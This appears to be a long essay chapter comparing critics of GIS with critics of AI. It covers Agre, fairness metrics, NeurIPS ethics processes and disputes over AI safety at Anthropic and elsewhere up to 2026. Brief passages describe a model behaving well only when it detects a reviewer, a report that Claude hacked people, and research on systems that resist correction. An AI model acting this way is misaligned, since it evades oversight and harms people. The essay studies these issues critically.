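Most critics of GIS came from outside the field, and some later learned the software. Philip Agre went the other way, from artificial intelligence to social science. He completed a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and spent several years trying to change how AI researchers thought about people before he left the field. In 1997 he published an essay about the attempt.

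### Philip Agre's reading problem

Agre (1997) recalls that he arrived at graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computers. When he looked to other fields for new ideas, he could not read their literature above a popular level. This was partly because of the vocabulary, but mostly because he read every text as a specification for a machine. Philosophy sounds like mysticism to an engineer who reads it that way. His training had taught him that language was either formal and exact or hopelessly vague, and that serious work meant making vague language formal.

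One of Agre's examples is the word "plan". To AI researchers of the time, a plan was a data structure that a program built and then carried out step by step. They also used the word for any order in what people do, from getting dressed to going shopping. Agre thought that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings. But when he denied that people follow plans, his colleagues took him to mean that human behaviour has no order, which would have been absurd.

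For a couple of years he filled notebooks with episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. He also read critics of AI, who led him to Heidegger. These books began to make sense only when he stopped translating them into mechanisms and learned their language on its own terms.

Schuurman blamed the language gap in GIS mainly on critics who had not written for the software's users. Agre's memoir suggests that clearer writing would have only partly helped, because a technically trained reader may convert whatever he reads into something to build. Stan Openshaw arguably did this at Friday Harbor, when he reduced the critique to a call for participation. Agre believed this habit was typical of AI, but one memoir can't show how common it was.

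Agre's colleagues told him to prove his alternative by building a better program. He and his fellow student David Chapman built Pengi, which played a video game by reacting to each situation instead of following a plan. Other researchers cited it widely, Agre thought partly because the Pentagon had become interested in battlefield robots that could cope with surprises. He came to see that Pengi repeated an old mistake, because it viewed its world from above, as a map reader does, and had no position within it.

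Agre called his goal critical technical practice, in which the same person builds systems and questions the assumptions behind them. The researcher starts with an assumption about people that looks wrong, works out what technical trouble it should cause, and checks whether that trouble occurs. If it does, the researcher treats it as evidence about the assumption and redesigns the system. If it doesn't, the notation or the choice of test may have hidden it. In the clinic example, an analyst who doubts that every place has an edge would expect the families near the spring to draw different outlines. If her database holds only one outline, she should ask who chose it.

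*Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masís 2014) concludes that Agre's lasting contribution was to compel technical practitioners to reflect on their own practice. "Compel" is too strong. Agre had moved on by 1997, and he wrote that others would have to judge whether his reforms had worked.

### Fairness research and its own conference

Agre criticised programs that reasoned with symbols. Machine learning, which has since displaced most of them, makes predictions from patterns in past records. Courts, lenders and employers came to use such predictions about people, which gave critics something more concrete to object to than a theory of planning.

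Ben Green, who edited *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), lists the scandals that followed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists could work on this complaint because it was about error rates. Suppose a program produces these results for two groups:

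| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people the program labelled were rearrested, so its maker can call it fair. But the program wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people in group A who were never rearrested, or 40 percent, compared with 80 of the 800 in group B, or 10 percent.

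Better programming can't remove the conflict entirely. Say that a share *r* of a group is later rearrested, that the program catches a share *t* of those people, and that a share *v* of its high-risk labels are correct. The share of everyone else that it wrongly labels is then

*r/(1 − r) × t × (1 − v)/v.*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *r* differs, the result must also differ, unless every high-risk label is correct. Somebody must therefore make a political choice about which kind of equality matters most.

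As with feminist GIS, researchers had turned a criticism into a method. The method also doesn't account for where the police patrol, which partly determines who is rearrested, so a program can satisfy any of these definitions and still reproduce the distortion in police records.

The subject grew quickly. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT, and a conference on AI, Ethics, and Society both first met in February 2018. In 2021, Green cited several dozen workshops on fairness and ethics at major computer science conferences and a list of more than 300 university courses on technology ethics.

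A separate conference gives critics a place to publish and review each other's work, but it also lets everyone else stay away. Some evidence suggests that critical work remained largely separate from mainstream machine learning. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 77 of 1,898 papers (4 percent) at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had social aspects as their main subject. Even that category was broad, covering AI safety and privacy as well as fairness. Two of the main studies of how NeurIPS authors write about ethics also appeared at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, where fewer of those authors were likely to see them.

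The fairness conference also seems to have spread at least one tool to the wider field. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards there, short documents that set out a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups. Two years later the NeurIPS organisers drew on model cards when they wrote a checklist for all their authors. It is harder to tell whether the conference spread the broader criticism too. A researcher could count how many NeurIPS papers that cite work from the conference use its arguments to question a project's purpose, rather than borrowing a measure from it.

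Green criticizes companies more than conferences. He argues that technology ethics in practice is "vague and toothless", focuses on individual engineers, and lets firms use the language of ethics to resist regulation. In the 1990s, Michael Curry and Jeremy Crampton made similar complaints about codes of ethics for GIS.

### Critics who get the technology wrong

Agre recalls that AI researchers often answered outside critics by claiming that the critics had missed a basic technical point. People still raise this objection against critical studies of AI, and sometimes they are right. Such a mistake matters most when the critic proposes a remedy. Someone who thinks a court's program is unfair because it uses each defendant's race may ask the court to delete race from the data. The program can still produce much the same results from addresses and past arrests, and the court will find it harder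 to measure the unfairness without data on race.

The usual reply is that people don't need technical fluency to report harm. A man jailed by a court because of a wrong address in his file knows the address is wrong, whether or not he knows how the program used it. The people who wrote to Lotus didn't need to understand geocoding either.

This reply is convincing for reports of harm but less so for explanations of it. The man in jail can't tell from his own case whether the program makes more mistakes about people like him. ProPublica needed the records of many defendants to show that. Critics who want to explain a harm or prescribe a cure should therefore understand the technology correctly, but developers have no good reason to demand the same of people who report a harm.

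Technical experts, in turn, may know little about the lives their work affects. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) mentions one sceptic's worry that computer scientists who try to foresee social effects will produce "speculative fiction". NeurIPS tested this in 2020 by asking every author to predict the social effects of their work.

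### The broader impact statements of 2020

Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018 that computer scientists should discuss the harms of their work as part of peer review. NeurIPS took up this idea in its call for papers for 2020, which required authors to add a statement of their work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

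The organisers were unclear about the penalty. They warned in the call that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, but said in their FAQ that they would not reject one solely because of its statement. The two rules are compatible, since a paper can describe harmful research in an excellent statement, but Nanayakkara and colleagues thought they could cause confusion.

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". A quarter of the papers on theory opted out, compared with 2 percent of those on applications. On average, authors used 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. The researchers admit that this count is crude, because an author can praise a medical use without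 using any of the listed words.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Most other papers had no one in that role. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers and found that most had spent less than two hours on their statements.

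Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Of the topics they counted, efficiency was the most common, at 30 percent, and authors usually treated it as a technical benefit. Bias appeared in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent and effects on jobs in 6 percent. Nearly two thirds mentioned somebody the work might affect, though often only a broad field such as healthcare. Some authors copied the organisers' suggested sentence, that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Others added a brief warning at the end. One paper noted that people could apply any reinforcement learning method, including its own, to military activities, a much more general point than Neil Smith had made in his essay on the Gulf War.

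These statements show that most authors could name a social issue when the organisers required it, but not that anyone changed their research. The organisers announced the rule when many projects were nearly finished, and authors generally described effects in hindsight.

### The checklist of 2021

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist covered limitations, reproducibility, research ethics and whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. Any discussion of social effects now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised to nine pages to make room.

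Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact". Their results allow a comparison with the year before:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statement compulsory, outside the page limit | Discussion encouraged, inside the page limit |
| Accepted papers that discussed their impact | 90% | 33% |
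| Median length | 138 words | 113 words in the main paper |

The search may have missed some discussions. The researchers read a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found none, but that is a small sample. Even if a fifth of the passed-over papers contained a discussion, the share in 2021 would still be under half, so most authors evidently had not formed the habit within a year.

The researchers then read 231 of the 2021 statements. In 14 percent, authors attributed harm to malicious users. Only 26 statements (11 percent) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2 percent) reported that the authors had taken steps to reduce one. Authors often left the problem to the method's users and advised them to be careful. This is sometimes fair, because a method's inventor may have no control over its uses, but the users may know far less than the inventor about how it fails.

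### Ethics review

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020, and this has lasted longer than the statement. Ordinary reviewers flag papers that worry them, and specialists in subjects such as privacy or discrimination then comment on those papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions in 2021. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that they were changed, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

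An experiment on the main review process also showed that the flags were unreliable. Two committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one committee had roughly a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other. The specialists agreed more often, though not reliably. The organisers' percentages imply that when two specialists read the same paper, both found an ethical issue in about 39 percent of cases, neither did in 35 percent, and they disagreed in 26 percent.

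For this reason, later totals are hard to interpret. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions flagged in its datasets track had fallen from 25 to 11 percent in a year, and took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. The fall could equally mean that reviewers had changed their minds about what to flag. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) shows that the previous year's chairs had published different totals for 2022.

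Liu and colleagues read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public for 2021. Two thirds recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6 percent recommended removing any. Whenever authors replied, they accepted at least some of the advice. One group agreed to replace Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and explained that it had used the collection only because an earlier paper had. A reviewer who catches this changes the research itself and may also stop the next group from copying it. The sample probably makes the process look better than it was, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private.

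### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, NeurIPS still did not require a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2025). The checklist remains in the 2026 author template and does not count towards the nine-page limit (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the checklist guidelines, NeurIPS rejects any paper without a checklist before review. Ethics review also continues, and in May 2026 NeurIPS asked for volunteers to review up to five papers each.

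Other institutions copied the approach. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, took much of its checklist from the 2021 version. Since 2025 it has required accepted papers to be published with their checklist answers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, ACL Rolling Review, 2025). Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting internal reviews.

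The compulsory statement clearly failed the test of survival. The fairness conference can't pass it until 2028, ethics review until 2030, and the checklist until 2031. NeurIPS already does much better on reach than the GIS Code of Ethics, because every author has to complete the checklist. The organisers can also refuse to publish a paper, which matters more to most researchers than losing a voluntary certificate would to a GIS analyst. Unlike GISCI, NeurIPS has published figures on its ethics reviews.

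There is less evidence that practice changed. Ethics reviewers persuaded some authors to replace a dataset or document their methods, but the most common result was an extra paragraph. Timing is part of the reason. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues object that conferences enforce their requirements only at the end of a project, after researchers have settled on their data, models and evaluation methods. They propose a review at the beginning. Funders could test this by assigning some projects at random to an early review and comparing the finished research with the original proposals.

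## AI safety and its outside critics, 2023 to 2026

The fairness conference and the NeurIPS ethics reviews dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and other harms from systems already in use. AI safety developed separately, as an outside critique of AI development. Its early members warned that somebody would build a machine more capable than people and lose control of it, at a time when most AI researchers dismissed the idea as science fiction. By 2023 its members had research posts in leading companies and the attention of governments, and the field was attracting outside critics of its own.

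### Speculative harms and present ones

The most familiar complaint is that safety researchers care more about what AI may do one day than about what it does now. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from existing products. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to everyday errors.

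Critics also object to how much attention AI safety takes up. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" the public debate in September 2026, and that this has happened at least once a year since the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023. One trigger in 2026 was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

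Safety researchers can answer that a one percent chance of AI killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, about as many as died in the Second World War. But nobody has measured that probability, and the same reasoning could justify neglecting almost any present harm.

Safety researchers have a better answer to their critics now than they had in 2023, because some of the harms they predicted have begun to happen. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to explain to Congress why Claude had hacked people, and that it blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter it later walked back.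 Even the AI Now Institute's list of present harms includes malware and the theft of Mexican government data, the sort of misuse safety researchers had warned about.

Another answer is that the critics have misjudged what the field does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They read these, kept 383, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that learns from wrongly labelled examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included papers on machines that resist correction or change their own code.

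This is good evidence that many researchers work on failures in current systems, but weaker evidence about the people the critics have in mind. Someone who makes image classifiers robust may never have called the work AI safety. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the review also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The search ended on 1 November 2023. Although one cluster of terms in the abstracts concerned trust, accountability and society, none of the eight types is discrimination, surveillance or job loss.

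### Safety of the model and safety of the clinic

That omission fits a complaint by Roel Dobbe, who comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in components. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment written for governments. Dobbe argues that the AI safety field confuses safety with a model's reliability, and that engineers can design safety only into the larger system.

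Suppose the council opens its clinic and uses a model to decide which callers need to see a doctor that day. The model handles 10,000 calls a year and gets 97 percent right, so it misjudges 300. Better training might raise its accuracy to 98 percent and leave 200 errors. But if a nurse reviews the doubtful calls and catches two thirds of the errors, 100 remain, with no change to the model. If the council has closed the telephone line on which patients used to complain, it may never hear about those 100.

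Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. A company that sells one model to clinics, banks and armies cannot know what checks each buyer will put on it.

The best reply is that one model may be used in thousands of such systems, with the same flaws in each. The nurse can catch ordinary mistakes, but she would have a much harder time catching a model that behaved well only when it detected a reviewer. Finding that behavior requires studying the model itself.

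Dobbe's principle can also excuse a developer too easily. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades and ranked Mistral last. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can run and alter the models themselves. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that these customers can add whatever safety controls their context requires. A bank with its own security staff probably can, but a small clinic would have to rely on the controls that came with the model.

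Some researchers have tried to bring the two views together. On 16 and 17 November 2023, safety researchers met specialists in fairness and accountability at Stanford (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). This is the closest AI safety has come to the Friday Harbor meeting of 1993. A related paper, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, finds considerable overlap in what the rival groups want from AI, despite past conflicts over priorities.

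*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and calls for judging each effort on its merits. This wider definition, like the name GIScience, would leave researchers free to ignore the critics' questions, and it would not by itself give anyone who studies bias a job or a grant.

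Some critics would not want to join anyway. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this broad definition tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". If the council should not be using a model to ration appointments at all, a programme to make the model safe addresses the wrong question. Robert Rundstrom had raised much the same objection about GIS and indigenous land in 1995.

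### A close network

Other critics focus more on who belongs to the field and how they came to agree. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. The paper describes four ways the ideas spread: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Shazeda Ahmed added that members had taken jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in how the world discusses AI.

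Agreement among AI safety researchers may be weaker evidence than it looks. If ten researchers work separately and each put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, their agreement is some evidence for that figure. If all ten learned the subject on the same forum, and a foundation that accepts the forum's arguments pays their salaries, their ten estimates may provide little more evidence than one. University departments have this problem too, but they also contain people who have no stake in the answer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the field escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

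Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, and describing how people came to believe the estimates cannot show that the estimates are wrong, just as army funding could not show that an overlay gave the wrong area. Concentrated funding is also common in research; the NCGIA, for example, depended on the NSF. It matters more whether a funder will pay for people who think its priorities are mistaken. One could check by comparing the grants that the field's main funders have given to known sceptics of catastrophic risk with those given to equally productive believers.

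The network is less united than it was. A critic on the effective altruists' own forum calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors (*What could be more topical on the EAF*). In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

### Selling capability as safety

Part of that split concerns whether safety work helps companies sell more powerful models. One version of the charge is about how safety is measured. *Safetywashing* (2024), by a group including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compared scores on safety tests with general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety tests correlated very closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore build a bigger model and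 present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

Five invented models show how the comparison works:

| Model | General ability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | 44 | 72 |
| 3 | 50 | 63 | 41 |
| 4 | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 55 |

To measure how well two rankings agree, statisticians can use

*1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),*

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Test A ranks the models almost exactly as general ability does, with only models 3 and 4 changing places, so the agreement is 0.9. For test B it is −0.3. A high score on test A reveals little that a buyer could not have guessed from the model's general ability, whereas test B measures something else.

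Hendrycks and his colleagues conclude that safety research should pursue goals that are empirically separable from general progress. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fund, since companies will pay for general progress anyway. It works less well as a definition of safety. If a more capable model misjudges fewer of the clinic's callers, the callers are safer, even if safety research deserves no credit for the improvement.

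The other version of the charge is about reputation. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models. According to The Next Web, the investor Bill Gurley attributed this to commercial self-interest, since such models compete with Anthropic's own.

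Anthropic can point to evidence that its views on safety hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned prospective shareholders of political backlash and "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its stance. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings so that shareholders cannot sue them later. A reputation for safety could also attract customers while annoying the government.

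### Asking the public

Companies and governments have responded to these criticisms in several ways, and the closest to participatory GIS is to ask the public how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, an approach it called Collective Constitutional AI. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge model responses, compared their views with its own written rules, and adopted some of the changes they favoured and rejected others.

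Both exercises changed something, which can't be said of many mapping projects. But a principle on disability is a modest result for a thousand people's work, and the companies chose the questions, the participants and what to do with the answers. The Milwaukee residents at least chose to ask about derelict houses. A comparable group might want to ask whether their council should use a chatbot at all, but neither company offered that question.

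Participants at the Stanford workshop thought safety researchers had largely overlooked community advocacy groups, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, though they were unsure what role such groups should have. They also asked how people could stay involved with a model's rules after its release, as citizens do with a national constitution when they go to court or break a law in protest. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, replied that outsiders first needed to see much more of how companies develop a model, or they would not know where to intervene.

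### Safety institutes without the word "safety"

Governments could do some of that examination. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, which Lazar and Nelson cited as a sign of AI safety's growing influence. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute.

Both governments renamed their AI safety institutes within two years. In February 2025 Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

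The AI institutes' new names came with narrower work, whereas a university consortium that changed "marginalised" groups to "non-involved" ones in the 1990s kept much the same research questions. The narrowing supports the critics who feared that attention to catastrophe would push out attention to discrimination, although ministers made the change and many safety researchers did not want it. The institutes kept their technical staff and went on testing models. They have survived reasonably well for bodies whose governments or priorities changed so soon after they opened, but they cannot pass the ten-year test until 2033.

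The older, broader idea of safety had briefly been official policy in Washington. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points to the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination, limits on data use and independent audits as parts of safety.

### The pledge to pause

Companies have also made their own promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits on the risks they would accept.

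In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic reasoned that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and do little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter also warns that weaker promises let companies develop AI faster, which gives every competitor another reason to weaken its own promises.

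The reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023. Anyone who promises to stop while others continue should expect the others to continue. The pause pledge lasted about two and a half years, whereas the GIS Code of Ethics has lasted more than twenty, probably partly because it requires so little of employers. Keeping the pledge could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the company gave it up before incurring that cost.

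According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses from 2024 to 2026. The institute's reviewers listed this as an emerging present harm, so a leading safety organisation has now taken up a form of Neil Smith's complaint about the Gulf War. A company ban is the kind of collective limit that GISCI never set for its members, but these reversals show how easily a company can lift one when the customer is large enough.

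In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed nine complaints about it. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for its rivals. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei treated Calvin's points about chips, computing deals and automated research as ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including the letter to Congress, and defended the change to the pause policy as necessary flexibility.

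Amodei also gave his own list of actions that had cost the company money. It included supporting a Californian safety law, strictly filtering for biological weapons, delaying a powerful model called Mythos, clashing with the US Department of War, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. This is a good way to argue, because a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to do all of this. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases.

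The list shows that Anthropic has made sacrifices, but the race to the top depends on whether its rivals followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies after Anthropic did, which is evidence that they followed. However, Bilge notes, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI has reportedly dismantled the team that applied its policy. If companies copy each other's safety measures, they can presumably also copy each other's decisions to drop them. A researcher could test this by dating when each company adopted and dropped each measure, and checking whether rivals usually did so after Anthropic.

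### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition organised by CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and public support. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

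The signatories are more surprising than the text. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations; Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the movements that AI safety grew out of; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. GIS had similarly mixed opponents in the 1980s, from traditionalists to social theorists.

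The wording has to suit a broad coalition whose members disagree about regulation. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which Verdon can read as too much regulation and Soares as too little. CAIS was more specific in its own announcement, where it said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

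Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, made a fuller argument the next day. He writes that leaders of AI companies admit their work might destroy humanity, and excuse it by saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that excuse can ever be good enough, but he argues that anyone who relies on it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary.

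This criticism is harder to answer than a complaint about branding, because it takes Amodei's beliefs as given and concerns what follows from them. Amodei's October reply addresses part of it, since supporting a safety law is an attempt to change the circumstances. He wrote again at length in late November, but about a different accusation, that Anthropic's plans would end with people handing power to AI systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

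The sale went ahead despite the statement, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors bought the shares nine months after the company weakened its best-known safety promise. Some may not have noticed, but the sale suggests that the promise was not their reason for investing.

### "The missing quadrant"

Eight days before the statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticised both the AI companies and some of their opponents in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by two questions: whether AI will transform society, and whether institutions, laws and habits will decide how quickly it does so. Many chief executives answer yes to the first and no to the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. People who defend existing professions and rules tend to give the opposite answers.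 Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both, and think too few others do.

They note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share the executives' assumptions. Both groups believe that the power of the models will decide almost everything, so the critics concentrate on slowing their development. St. Martin and Wing complained in 2007 that GIS courses presented one technology advancing along a single path. A critic who accepts that picture of AI and only wants slower progress has conceded a good deal to the executives.

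Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. If an executive predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but stops too early, and they want to know whether researchers could speed up trials without making them less safe. They also want societies to prepare for AI accidents and misuse, not only try to prevent them, and call this resilience the most neglected defence.

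Much depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. In the same month as their essay, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had been open for more than 160 years. A computer can check a proof, so this result fits their distinction, but it also shows how much AI can do on checkable tasks. If the gap closes quickly, institutions may not have time to adapt, and slowing development would be the better plan. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time.

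### Limits of the comparison with GIS

Taylor and Openshaw worked in the same department, and critics and GIS researchers went to the same conferences and applied to the same foundation, so they had to deal with each other. Some critics of AI safety work in universities alongside people who study it, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh does at Carnegie Mellon, but much of the research they criticise is done at companies and specialist non-profits. No funder has the authority over both sides that the NSF had over the NCGIA. A government institute might come closest, but it tests unreleased models largely by agreement with their developers.

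Critics of AI also have less access to what they criticize than critics of GIS had. A geographer who distrusted GIS could buy the software and learn everything it did to a parcel of land. Someone who distrusts AI can subscribe to a chatbot, but can't see what data the company trained it on or which dangers the company found and fixed. Open-weight models narrow this gap somewhat, because anyone with enough computing power can study them. That may be why so many people who otherwise care little about safety support the charge that it is a pretext for closing models off.

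The largest difference from GIS is that people in AI safety both criticize AI and build it. Nadine Schuurman had urged critics of GIS to work with the technology, but she did not mean that critics such as Pickles and Sheppard should start a rival to Esri. The founders of Anthropic did the equivalent in AI. They left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first, and in 2021 they started a competitor that has come to sell more AI than almost any other company.

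No GIS critic ever had that much influence over a product, and none had shareholders. A critic with a university post could tell a council not to use GIS at all and lose nothing. Anthropic's staff can still say that some models should not be built, but the company now depends on building them. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said when he resigned that each was more concerned with beating its competitors than with safety.

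## Interpretability, its critics and its users in other fields, 2016 to 2026

A nurse who reviews an AI model's decisions can catch its ordinary mistakes, but she would probably miss a model that behaved well only when it detected that she was reviewing it. Many AI safety researchers hope to catch such models through interpretability, the study of why a model gives the outputs it does. Doctors and scientists want explanations for other reasons. Most of interpretability's critics build or study models themselves, so they have written more about faulty measurements and weak comparisons than about war or ownership.

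### Lipton's question and Rudin's alternative

Researchers were calling models interpretable before they agreed on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that they gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models. Some wanted to know whether to trust a model, some wanted to know whether it would still work after release, and others wanted to use it to learn about the world.

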